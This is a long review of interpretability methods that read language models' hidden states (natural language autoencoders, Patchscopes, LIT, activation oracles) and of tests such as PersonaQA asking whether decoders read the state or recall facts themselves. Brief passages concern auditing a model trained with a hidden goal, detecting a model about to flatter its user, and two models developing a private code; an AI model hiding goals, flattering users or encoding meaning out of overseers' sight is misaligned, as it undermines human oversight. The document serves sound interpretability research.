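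### Natural language autoencoders

All these trained methods need questions whose answers the researchers already know. Another approach has the decoding model compress the state into something a person can inspect. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), an encoder reduces the states to a short list of active concepts, and a separate model answers questions using only that list. The encoder does not receive the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to a particular answer.

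Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use text as the compressed form. Their method trains two models, both starting as copies of the inspected model:

1. The verbalizer receives one hidden state in place of a token embedding, inside a fixed prompt, and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
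2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector $\hat h$, which should match the original state $h$.

Training minimises the squared distance $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average state. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

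An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it for the features a language model would use to predict what follows a snippet of text. This gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4. In the main stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each state, and reinforcement learning favours those from which the reconstructor best recovers the state. The reconstructor also learns to produce better vectors from the descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far. The final FVE was 0.6–0.8.

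The output is a few short paragraphs about the passage so far and what may come next. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, the description of its state at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit", the word it later used to end the second line. A description of the state at "Miles Davis" would probably give the kind of text, the topic and some likely continuations. The trumpet might be among them, but the user can't ask for it. Attributes may also be less prominent because most of these autoencoders read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In GPT-J, the relation map for sports had already begun to fail by that depth.

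The researchers measured how informative the descriptions are with five tests in which they knew something the state should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though not always by much. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 score rose from 83% to 86%, so the initial training on summaries had already produced most of that score. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests are therefore useful for comparing stages of training, but they don't show that the hidden state is needed to get these answers.

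Another test used a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. When the prompt was general, such as "What is your hidden goal?", the verbalizer's descriptions sometimes named the study. The prompt didn't mention the study, so the information must have come from weights. But the verbalizer started as a copy of this version of Haiku, so the information may have been only in the verbalizer's weights and not in the hidden state.

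### Does a good reconstruction make each statement true?

Anthropic's article *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), published with the paper, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. This definition applies to the description as a whole and is much less informative about any single attribute in it.

If a musician's instrument accounts for 2% of the variance in a set of hidden states, a description that omits the instrument but gets everything else right can still reach an FVE of 0.98. A description that gives a random wrong instrument instead would reach about 0.96, if the reconstructor decodes it as if it were correct. Both scores are well above the 0.6–0.8 that the autoencoders achieve, so a wrong instrument could easily go unnoticed.

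A true statement can be just as hard to check. Because the reconstructor is itself made from a language model, it may produce nearly the same vector from a description that begins with "Miles Davis" whether or not the word "trumpeter" follows. The verbalizer could also have added "trumpeter" from its own weights without making the reconstruction worse. The reconstruction can therefore be accurate even if the state only identifies Davis.

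In experiments, verbalizers made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training while reconstruction improved. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. General claims about the topic were more often right than names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text. A description is therefore probably less reliable about an entity's specific attributes, such as "trumpet", than about broader ones, such as "musician".

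Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Deleting true claims did more harm on average than deleting false ones, but individual results were so noisy that the reconstructor can serve only as a weak check. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. But false information the model has learned about an entity might recur too, as might a plausible guess by the verbalizer. All these checks concern claims about the input text. They can't be applied directly to an attribute the model recalls from its weights, such as Davis playing the trumpet, because the text may not mention it.

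The two models could also develop a private code, in which the words help the reconstructor but don't mean what they appear to mean. In early runs without the training on summaries, some descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose, so training for reconstruction alone doesn't guarantee meaningful text. The finished autoencoders seem largely free of this problem, because paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

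In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the interpretability site Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin (2026) describe informally trying the reconstructor on text from other sources. They gave it short labels for features (directions that another interpretability tool had found in Gemma's hidden states) and compared its output with the features. The match was almost always very poor. They suspect a flaw in their approach, but the result is a reason not to test for an attribute by entering "plays the trumpet" into the reconstructor and measuring how close its output is to the entity's hidden state.

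Changing a claim in the description and observing the effect on the inspected model gives better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description from the couplet and changed related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's state. Opus 4.6 then changed its rhyme as intended in about half of the attempts, though some of the new lines were odd. For Davis, one could replace "trumpet" with "guitar" and see whether the model then calls him a guitarist. If it did, that would show that the edited direction affects the model's answer, as the altered state did in GPT-J, but the original state might still not have contained information about the trumpet.

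### Cost, calibration and expressiveness

| Readout | Training | Output for one state |
|---|---|---|
| Same-model patching | none | a continuation of each inspection prompt |
| SelfIE | none | a summary, or a reply to a request |
| LIT | 16,732 examples | an answer to each question |
| Activation oracle | about 1 million examples | an answer to each question |
| Natural language autoencoder | summaries, then reinforcement learning on two models | an unprompted description of up to about 500 tokens |

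Same-model patching takes the least compute to set up, although trying every pair of layers can take hundreds of runs for a single state. Training an oracle took about 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B, and 90 GPU-hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage of an autoencoder alone took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or about 580 GPU-hours. Neuronpedia hosts finished autoencoders for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, so anyone studying those models can skip the training. Running an autoencoder still takes compute, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

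None of these methods gives a dependable probability that an attribute is in the state. Patching gives next-token probabilities, but these also depend on the wording of the inspection prompt. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles weren't trained to express uncertainty, and they often answer when they should not. On yes/no questions, the oracles for Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. When Bauer and colleagues tested whether the original oracle could tell if a model was about to flatter its user, its answers were right only 50% of the time, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" ranked a positive case above a negative one 83% of the time. For yes/no questions about an entity, it is therefore better to compare these scores across many entities than to rely on the oracle's one-word answer.

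For open questions, Bauer and colleagues suggest asking several times and keeping only answers that the oracle gives consistently. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Requiring at least eight of ten answers to agree raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. The oracle had no other way to learn the secret words, so agreement was a good sign that it was reading them from the states. Agreement is weaker evidence for a well-known entity such as Miles Davis, because an oracle that recognises him might answer "trumpet" all ten times from its own knowledge.

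The trained methods can express more than patching can. An oracle can answer a question about why someone left a band, but it may be hard to write a prompt that patching can complete with the same information. However, a question can suggest its own answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into question-answering models, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%, and the models sometimes gave confident explanations with no basis in the text. For this reason, they argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence. For example, if a verbalizer mentions a trumpet without being asked about instruments, the mention can't have come from the question.

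## Could the decoding model have answered without the hidden state?

Suppose an inspection prompt turns the hidden state for Miles Davis into the word "trumpet". The state may already have held his instrument as content. Or it may have been only an identifier, with enough information to distinguish him from other people, and the decoding model then retrieved the instrument from its own weights. An official can likewise use a passport number to look up a date of birth that the number doesn't contain. A real state may be a mixture, with "jazz musician" as content and the instrument left for the decoding model to retrieve.

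Both explanations can predict the same output. In the four-word example, we can add a fourth component to each hidden state that is 1 for Miles Davis and 0 for everyone else, and give it a weight of 0 in every row of $W_U$. The state $(0, 0, 0, 1)$ then identifies Miles Davis but encodes nothing else about him. Projecting it gives each of the four words a score of 0 and a probability of 0.25. If we patch it in below an MLP sublayer that adds $(2, -1, -1, 0)$ whenever the fourth component is 1, "trumpet" becomes the most likely word, with a probability of 0.57.

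The state $(2, -1, -1, 1)$, which already contains the instrument, also gives "trumpet" after that sublayer, at 0.79, so the top word alone can't show which state went in. Switching the sublayer off distinguishes the two states, because the identifier goes back to 0.25 for every word while the other state still gives "trumpet".

### Why early patching makes this worse

Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that patching "does not guarantee that the patched representation itself stores all that information", because the layers after the patch can add information.

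The earlier a state is patched in, the more the decoding model can add to it. According to Geva and colleagues, the early MLP sublayers add most of a model's associations to the last token of a name. A state patched in below those sublayers can receive the same associations as a name the model has just read. Most methods in use patch there. LIT, for example, passes the states through all 32 layers of the decoding model. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) re-implemented LIT, SelfIE, Patchscopes and activation oracles to compare them, and inserted the state at the first or second layer in every case.

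Some of the Patchscopes results fit the identifier explanation quite well. The advantage of patching over a linear probe was most consistent for states from early layers. If an attribute were already present there in a simple form, a probe with enough training data should find it too. Ghandeharioun and colleagues draw a similarly careful conclusion: the early state contains enough for the model's own computation to reach the attribute, which needn't be explicit in the state. (Many of their probes had very little training data, which also helps to explain the gap.)

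### Giving the model the text instead

Li and colleagues asked whether the usual benchmarks can be solved without hidden states. They call information privileged if inspecting a model's internal states reveals it but prompting the model does not. To look for such information, they compared LIT and Patchscopes with a zero-shot baseline, in which the same model receives the original text and the question but no hidden states.

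The questions covered six relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues. Each text was a short passage that mentions the subject, such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the decoding model had to complete a prompt such as "The official currency of x". A response counted as correct if it contained the answer within the first 20 generated tokens. Llama 3.1 8B was both the inspected and the decoding model, and the readout scores are averages over source layers 1 to 15.

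| Relation | Zero-shot | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Food, country | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Athlete, position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Athlete, sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Product, company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Star, constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

With Ministral 8B in both roles, the averages were 0.68 for zero-shot, 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes. Li and colleagues conclude that neither readout outperforms the baseline. That holds for the averages, but with Llama, LIT did significantly better than the baseline on both questions about athletes.

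The Patchscopes figure is also uncertain. When Li and colleagues ran their released code one job after another instead of in parallel, the Llama average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, and the score for athletes' sports rose to 0.86, above the baseline. They attribute the change to non-determinism, but the order of independent runs should hardly matter, so an undetected fault in one of the two versions seems at least as likely. The average stays below the baseline either way, even though Patchscopes was scored as correct if any target layer gave the answer.

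The original Patchscopes experiment couldn't have separated the two explanations either. Because it included only facts that GPT-J could complete from text, a text baseline with the same prompts would have scored 100%.

### Rebuilding the text from the states

A readout doesn't receive the text, so the zero-shot result doesn't show whether it could have answered from the text in practice. Li and colleagues tested this by training models called inverters to reconstruct the input text from hidden states, using 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary chat model that had no access to the hidden states.

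The inverter reproduced the input almost word for word when it was given the layer-15 states of every token. It scored 95 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. The better of two inverters, a small model called T5-Base, scored 13 when it was given a single state.

| States supplied | Readout | Readout's accuracy | Accuracy from rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|
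| Every token | LIT | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| One token | Patchscopes, best of all target layers | 0.38 | about 0.3 |
| One token | Patchscopes, layer 15 into the first layer | about 0.1 | about 0.3 |

These are averages over the six relations for Llama. The LIT result is the clearest, because its states contain nearly the whole input and a model given only the rebuilt input does just as well. Li and colleagues repeated the inversion at layer 7 and got much the same result for complete sets of states, so the input's wording can still be recovered well into the network.

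Some of LIT's answers look like repetitions of the input. When asked for the currency in the passage about the New Zealand coin, it answered that the official currency of New Zealand is the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. A model reading a stored attribute of New Zealand would be unlikely to give that answer. LIT also gave paella's country of origin as the Balearic Islands, after a passage that began with the islands and then discussed the dish. Li and colleagues chose the paella example to illustrate a different kind of failure, so neither example shows how common repetition is.

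For a single state, the results are more mixed. Rebuilt text did about as well as Patchscopes on currencies, foods and products, but much worse on sports, positions and constellations. The state may carry facts about those last three that the rebuilt text loses. Patchscopes might also have done better on them because it had 32 attempts per state, which helps most when a relation has few possible answers. When Li and colleagues allowed Patchscopes only one target layer, its accuracy on sports fell from 0.73 to 0.16, below the 0.49 that rebuilt text reached with the better inverter.

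The inversion test has its own weakness, because the rebuilt text may contain more than the original. From a single state, T5-Base turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Both places are football grounds, so the rebuilt text lost the name but kept the kind of place. The inverter may have inferred this from the rest of the phrase, or the state may have held "football stadium" as content. In the second case, a correct answer from the rebuilt text would partly depend on an attribute that the inspected model had added. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely because they trained the inverters to reproduce the input exactly. That argument is good when the inverter succeeds, but weaker for single states, where the inverter mostly fails and has to output something plausible.

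The single-state scores probably also understate what inversion can do, because T5-Base's training stopped before it converged. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that writes text whose hidden state closely matches a given one. The model found closer matches than a search through a large corpus. In 12 of 21 languages and domains absent from its training, it did so even when the search used text from the same domain. But a close match needn't mention the same entity, and the evaluation didn't include questions about attributes.

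### What a tie can show

Li and colleagues write that if LIT and Patchscopes were using privileged knowledge, they would be expected to beat the zero-shot baseline, because all three use the same parameters. But the shared parameters seem to be a reason to expect a tie. Suppose Llama's parameters store 64 of 100 facts, and it gets those 64 right when given the text. If its hidden states contain those facts, a perfect readout also gets 64 right. If the states only identify the entity, the copy of Llama that decodes them recalls the same 64. Both explanations predict a tie, so a tie isn't evidence against either.

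Their narrower conclusion is sound. These questions can be answered from the text, so a high score is no evidence that a readout has found anything the inspected model added. As they put it, such a benchmark can only show whether information about the input has been *removed* from the states.

A tie also doesn't mean that the readout didn't use the state. The request "The official currency of x" doesn't name a country, and neither readout has the passage about the coin. Without the state, the decoding model could only guess a common currency, so the state must have supplied something about New Zealand, if only its name. The model could have answered without the state if it had the text, but it may have got the text from the state.

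LIT's lead of seven or eight points over the baseline on the questions about athletes could come from information in the hidden states or from LIT's training in short answers. The baseline's chat model was often too wordy to reach its answer within 20 tokens. Scoring longer outputs would help distinguish these explanations. If the baseline caught up, there would be no lead left to attribute to the hidden states.

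### Controls that could separate the explanations

Several changes to the patching procedure would give better evidence. The table shows each one applied to a readout that normally returns "trumpet" for Miles Davis.

| Control | "Trumpet" still appears | "Trumpet" disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the placeholder unpatched | The prompt alone suggests it | The answer depends on the patch |
| Patch in another entity's state | It is a default answer, or true of both entities | The answer depends on the entity |
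| Patch in the name's input embedding | The decoding model can recall it from the name | Earlier layers added something necessary |
| Patch into a late layer | The state probably held it | Unclear |
| Switch off MLP sublayers after the patch | The state probably held it | The MLP sublayers recalled it, or the intervention broke the readout |

The first two controls test whether the readout depends on the state at all. SelfIE's relevancy score, which compares each word's probability with and without the inserted state, is a version of the unpatched placeholder. Another of Li and colleagues' experiments, which put wrong answers into the request, shows why this control is needed. For the New Zealand coin, LIT rejected a tentative suggestion of the forint, but when told that the currency must be the shekel, it replied that the currency "is indeed the Shekel".

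Using another entity's state is a stricter test because it changes only the entity. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar comparison, but with fine-tuned models instead of people. Each model had its own target word, and the method described how its hidden states differed from those of the original model. Descriptions rarely mentioned another model's word, but "book" and "song" were exceptions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with other target words. Even if every description of the "book" model contained the word, a mention would be only 2.5 times as likely for that model as for another. In readouts of musicians, "guitar" or "American" could easily appear just as often for the wrong person.

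*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) reports a clean patching result on a different task, in which a prompt overrides the usual meaning of a word. Patching in states from the same test item restored nearly all of the measured effect, or more than all of it, in every model. With states from a different item, average recovery was negative, and even the best of 50 random controls per model stayed below zero.

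However, replacing Davis's state with a pianist's changes both the identifier and any content, so a change in output from "trumpet" to "piano" is consistent with both explanations. The other three controls are needed to tell them apart.

Patching in the input embedding instead of the hidden state tests whether the decoding model can do all the recall itself, since the embedding shouldn't contain much factual content beyond the word's associations. If patching the embedding of "France" into "The capital of x" works as well as patching in a layer-10 state, there is no reason to conclude that the layer-10 state encodes the capital. The test for "Miles Davis" needs the embeddings of all the name's tokens because, as with the relation maps, the embedding of "Davis" alone doesn't identify him.

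Patching into a late layer leaves the decoding model fewer layers in which to recall anything. If the hidden state were an identifier and the model needed its early and middle layers to look up the attribute, we would expect lower accuracy at late target layers, as in GPT-J. Ghandeharioun and colleagues instead explain the lower accuracy by the leftover placeholder.

Scoring only the first generated token, which the placeholder can't affect, would be an easy way to check their explanation. If accuracy still fell, the placeholder wouldn't be the main cause. The state could still contain the attribute, though, because a late patch may also leave the model too few layers to combine the state with the relation in the prompt. Success at a late layer is therefore much more informative than failure, but it isn't conclusive, because Geva and colleagues found some attention heads in upper layers whose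 weights link a subject directly to its attribute.

The most direct test of recall is to switch off the MLP sublayers at the patched position, as in the four-component example. But removing many updates can damage the computation in other ways. One could check for this with an attribute that the source text states and the model can't have learned, such as the invented instrument in "the vorphone player Miles Davis". If the altered decoding model can read "vorphone" from that state but not "trumpet" from an ordinary Davis state, the loss of "trumpet" is probably due to missing recall. If it can read neither, other damage could explain the loss.

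The result can also depend on the choice of intervention. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) re-examined the evidence that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early and middle MLP sublayers at the last token of the subject. One way to test this is to corrupt the subject with random noise, restore the original MLP outputs a few layers at a time, and measure how far the right answer recovers. On 145 pairs of prompts, the peak in recovery at those layers was much weaker when the subject was replaced with a different one instead of corrupted with noise. A result from switching off MLP sublayers would therefore be more convincing if it also held when their outputs were replaced with those for another entity. In Qwen models, where Choe and colleagues found a larger role for early attention, one would need to test the attention sublayers in the same way.

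In all of these controls, a missing answer is weaker evidence than a surviving one, especially when the decoding model has been specially trained. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in the hidden states from an oracle's ability to put it into words, and studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle that never says "trumpet" may have lost the ability to report it. Measuring the probability of each candidate instrument can catch partial effects that a one-word answer would hide. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, found that scoring a list of candidates this way was more accurate than free-text answers for all four oracles they tested.

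### How AObench tries to resist text inversion

Bauer and colleagues designed AObench, released in June 2026, with text inversion in mind. Karvonen and colleagues had already taken a precaution when they trained the original oracles. In the text-prediction task, the tokens to predict never overlap with those whose states the oracle receives, so the oracle can't succeed by reproducing its input. But the task still trains it to recover nearby text.

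AObench has eleven tests. The one that addresses the problem most directly gives the oracle states from the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ in meaning. For example, the sentence "He practised it every morning" could follow a paragraph about a trumpet or one about a piano. An oracle that only recovers the words of the sentence would describe both cases the same way.

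Bauer and colleagues call this a relatively clean test of whether an oracle uses information specific to the states, and they saw considerable improvement on it. But the test doesn't entirely rule out text inversion. Attention copies information forward, so the states of the later sentence may contain traces of the word "trumpet" from the paragraph before, and an oracle could pass by recovering that word. Passing shows only that the oracle used information beyond the supplied tokens.

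Other tests cover things the text doesn't state. The oracle has to predict which answer a model would give to a multiple-choice question if someone interrupted its reasoning, or whether the model is about to abandon its current approach. A capable reader of the text could often guess these too. The secret-word test is harder to pass without the hidden state, because neither the text nor the oracle's own weights reveal the word. But success on it may not carry over to facts about entities. Fine-tuning a model on one word probably makes that word prominent in many hidden states, whereas Davis's instrument is just one of the many facts a model learns about many people.

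A few of the tests look more vulnerable. Identifying the subject area of a passage requires only the text. In another test, the decoding model has to give the numbers in an equation from the equation's own hidden states. Recovering the text would be enough for this, unless the number is a result that the text leaves out.

Bauer and colleagues also recommend comparing oracles with a model that has only the text. On questions about why Qwen3-8B was about to change its approach, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given the last token's hidden state and 2.10 when given the last 50 states. It matched Qwen3-8B reading the full text at about 20 states and scored higher at 50. The comparison favours the oracle because it was trained to answer such questions and the text reader was not.

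Early in the project, they tried a fairer version, training a model on the same task with the text in place of the hidden states. It performed about as well as the oracle. They are too unsure of this result to treat it as strong evidence, and they note that a copy of the inspected model can compute the same states internally from the text. Li and colleagues' tie presents the same difficulty, since giving the decoding model the text is nearly equivalent to giving it the states as long as it has the inspected model's knowledge.

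## What happens when the two models know different things?

When the decoding model knows everything the inspected model knows, it is hard to tell whether its answers come from the hidden state or from its own weights. This is easier to tell when the inspected model knows something the decoding model doesn't. Suppose the inspected model has learned that an invented musician, Ada Trell, plays the tuba, and the decoding model has never read about her. If the decoding model is given the inspected model's hidden state for her name and answers "tuba", it can't have retrieved that fact from its own weights.

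| Inspected model knows the fact | Decoding model knows the fact | Possible sources of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | the state, the decoding model's weights, or a guess |
| Yes | No | the state or a guess |
| No | Yes | the decoding model's weights or a guess |
| No | No | a guess |

Guessing is possible in every case, so the test also needs facts that are hard to guess.

### Seventy-two invented people

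Li and colleagues built a dataset called PersonaQA for this purpose. It gives each of 72 invented people a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The dataset has three versions.

| Version | Person | Country | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | Mohammad Aziz | Pakistan | cricket | Scrabble |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz | France | skiing | Ticket to Ride |
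| PersonaQA-Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna | Veloria | zephyrball | Lexical Read |

In the original version, the attributes fit the names, so a model that wasn't trained on text about Aziz could still guess Pakistan. Shuffling the attributes among the people removes that clue, but the attributes are still real, so a model that guesses popular sports will sometimes be right. The Fantasy version replaces both the names and the attributes with invented words, which leaves almost nothing to base a guess on.

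To teach a model these facts, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts per version. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each version, using ordinary next-token prediction. They tested the Fantasy copy with prompts such as "Gravos Brixuna is from". Its accuracy ranged from 0.50 for board games to 0.92 for music, while the original Llama scored zero on all six attributes. The copy had learned most but not all of the facts, so even a perfect readout would score below 1.

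In the test, each fine-tuned copy read the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz", or the same sentence with another name. The decoding model, which had not been trained on the invented people, received the resulting hidden states and had to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for x". The researchers scored the completions as in their earlier experiments, so Patchscopes again had 32 attempts per state.

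### Near zero once the names give no clue

| Version and method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, text only | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Original, Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Original, LIT | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled, text only | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
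| Shuffled, Patchscopes | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Shuffled, LIT | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

On the Fantasy version, every method scored zero on every attribute.

LIT scored 0.72 for countries in the original version, twice the text-only baseline's score. But the decoding model can infer Pakistan from the name alone, and the baseline again loses points for wordy replies, so the score doesn't show that LIT read the country from the hidden states. When the names gave no clue, LIT got 3% of countries right.

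The exceptions are Patchscopes' scores for sports and board games in the shuffled version, both significantly above the baseline. Li and colleagues suspected that 32 attempts were enough to get the right answer by luck. To check, they prompted an ordinary Llama chat model 32 times per question, without giving it any hidden states, and counted a success if any reply was right. It scored 0.19 on both topics, compared with 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games with Patchscopes. Luck therefore accounts for most of both Patchscopes scores. It may account for all of them, because the chat model's long replies again lowered its score.

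The results for Ministral 8B followed the same pattern. LIT named the right country for everyone in the original version and for 1% in the shuffled one. Patchscopes' only success on the Fantasy version was a scoring error, caused by the expected answer appearing inside a longer word.

### Pakistan or France?

To find out what the decoding model output when it scored low, Li and colleagues took the copy of Llama that had learned the shuffled facts and scored its readouts against the original attributes. LIT gave the country that fits the name 94% of the time, so for Mohammad Aziz it would typically output Pakistan, although the inspected model had learned France. The researchers conclude that the decoding model relies on its own world knowledge even when the hidden states conflict with it.

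This conclusion may be right, but LIT may instead have read the state correctly. The inspected model is also a Llama, so it presumably associated the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on texts about 72 people is unlikely to have erased that association. Its state for the name may therefore encode Pakistan, with or without France. In that case, LIT's answer would be wrong only as a prediction of the model's output when it is asked the question directly.

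The researchers also ran the reverse test, scoring the copy that had learned the original facts against the shuffled attributes. Together, the two tests let us compare a model that had learned the shuffled facts with one that had not, though the researchers don't stress this comparison.

| Shuffled attribute recovered | From the copy that learned it | From the copy that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Country, Patchscopes | 0.09 | 0.08 |
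| Sport, Patchscopes | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Board game, Patchscopes | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Country, LIT | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Sport, LIT | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Board game, LIT | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Teaching the inspected model that Aziz is from France barely changed how often a readout gave France. This is the study's strongest evidence that the two methods recovered little or nothing of what the model had learned. The comparison also controls for lucky guesses, which are equally likely whether or not the model was taught this fact.

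### Teaching the decoding model the invented world

If the word "Veloria" never appeared in the decoding model's training data, the model may be unable to name that country even if the state encodes it. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the decoding model on Fantasy texts too. They used a larger set of 200 people, with at most ten possible values per attribute. The inspected model learned about all 200 people, while the decoding model learned about only some of them and was tested on the rest. They also trained a linear probe on the layer-15 states for 160 people and tested it on the remaining 40.

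A second experiment reversed the mismatch. The decoding model was the same, but the inspected model was an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on text about anyone in the invented world.

| Attribute | Patchscopes, both models trained | LIT, both models trained | Probe | Patchscopes, only decoding model trained | LIT, only decoding model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
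| Food | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Music | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

With both models trained, the scores rose from zero to between 0.15 and 0.47. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a readout's accuracy may depend more on knowledge the two models share than on faithful decoding. Their design doesn't quite support this, because the decoding model had no training on the people in the test and so couldn't recall their attributes. The two models shared the vocabulary of the invented world, which would help the decoding model put an encoded attribute into words but would also help it guess.

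If all ten values of an attribute are equally common, a single guess is right 10% of the time. Patchscopes has 32 attempts, and if these produce four different values, one of them will be right 40% of the time without reading the hidden state. Its average of 0.35 is therefore very weak evidence that it reads the state. LIT has only one attempt, so its average of 0.24 is more informative. But the test has only 40 people, so a score of 0.20 means eight correct answers, and guessing would give about four, or more if some values are more common than others.

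The probe's scores are about as low as LIT's, but it is clearer where they come from, because a linear probe has no knowledge of its own. It also can't succeed by recognising people, since the people in its test were new to it and their attributes were unrelated to their names. To the extent that it beat guessing, the states must have encoded the attributes in a form shared across people. The scores for country are low for a different reason, which is that the inspected model itself reached only 0.20 on countries when prompted directly, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 on the other attributes.

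The result is clearer when the mismatch is reversed. An ordinary Llama's states can't contain facts about people absent from its training data, so a faithful readout should have scored zero. Instead, the scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.50, and the averages were slightly higher than when the inspected model did know the facts. We can't tell how many correct answers the decoding model recalled and how many it guessed, but none came from the inspected model's knowledge. Anyone who uses a larger or newer model to describe a smaller one's states faces the same risk.

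### A decoding model trained on more varied tasks

Karvonen and colleagues responded to these results by testing their activation oracles. The original PersonaQA wasn't public, so they built their own version with guidance from its creators. Their version has 100 people and 500 texts for each. They used only shuffled attributes, because shuffling removes the clue in the name but keeps the attributes in words that every model knows.

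They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5 on these texts. The oracles had been trained only on states from the original models, so they had learned nothing about the 100 people. Each oracle received the states for "My name is" followed by a name, and then a question such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

For the open models, an untrained decoding model answered about 5% of the questions correctly, and an oracle trained on the full mixture answered about 14%. Guessing would also score roughly 5%, because many attribute values belong to only three to five of the 100 people. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle reached 35%, although narrower training did about as well as the full mixture.

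Some of the gain from 5% to 14% could come from better-formed guesses, since a trained oracle is more likely to answer with the name of a popular food. A second test favors common answers less because it has equal numbers of questions whose right answers are "yes" and "no". On that test, the oracles clearly beat both the untrained decoding models and oracles trained only on LatentQA's data, for all four inspected models, so they were probably reading some of the attributes from the states.

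Claude's higher score is hard to interpret because several things differed at once. The researchers retrained all of the Claude oracle's weights, whereas the open-model oracles used small add-on matrices called LoRA adapters. The Claude oracle also trained on states from a single middle layer and received only the last three states of each prompt. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that either these differences or the way Claude learned the facts may explain its score.

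We also don't know the best possible score. Many values had only three to five people, too few to train a probe, so Karvonen and colleagues cite the 25% that Li and colleagues' probe averaged on the Fantasy people. That figure can't serve as a ceiling here because it comes from a different dataset and different models, and the Claude oracle exceeded it.

The fine-tuned models themselves were also less reliable on yes/no questions. They correctly answered more than 80% of open questions, such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?", but only about 55% of yes/no questions, such as whether that sport is hockey, which is close to chance. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the states may not encode the facts robustly. Another possibility is that the models are biased towards one answer, as the Qwen oracles were towards "No". For Llama and Qwen, the oracles did better on the yes/no questions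 than the inspected models, so the states seem to contain information that those models failed to use in this format.

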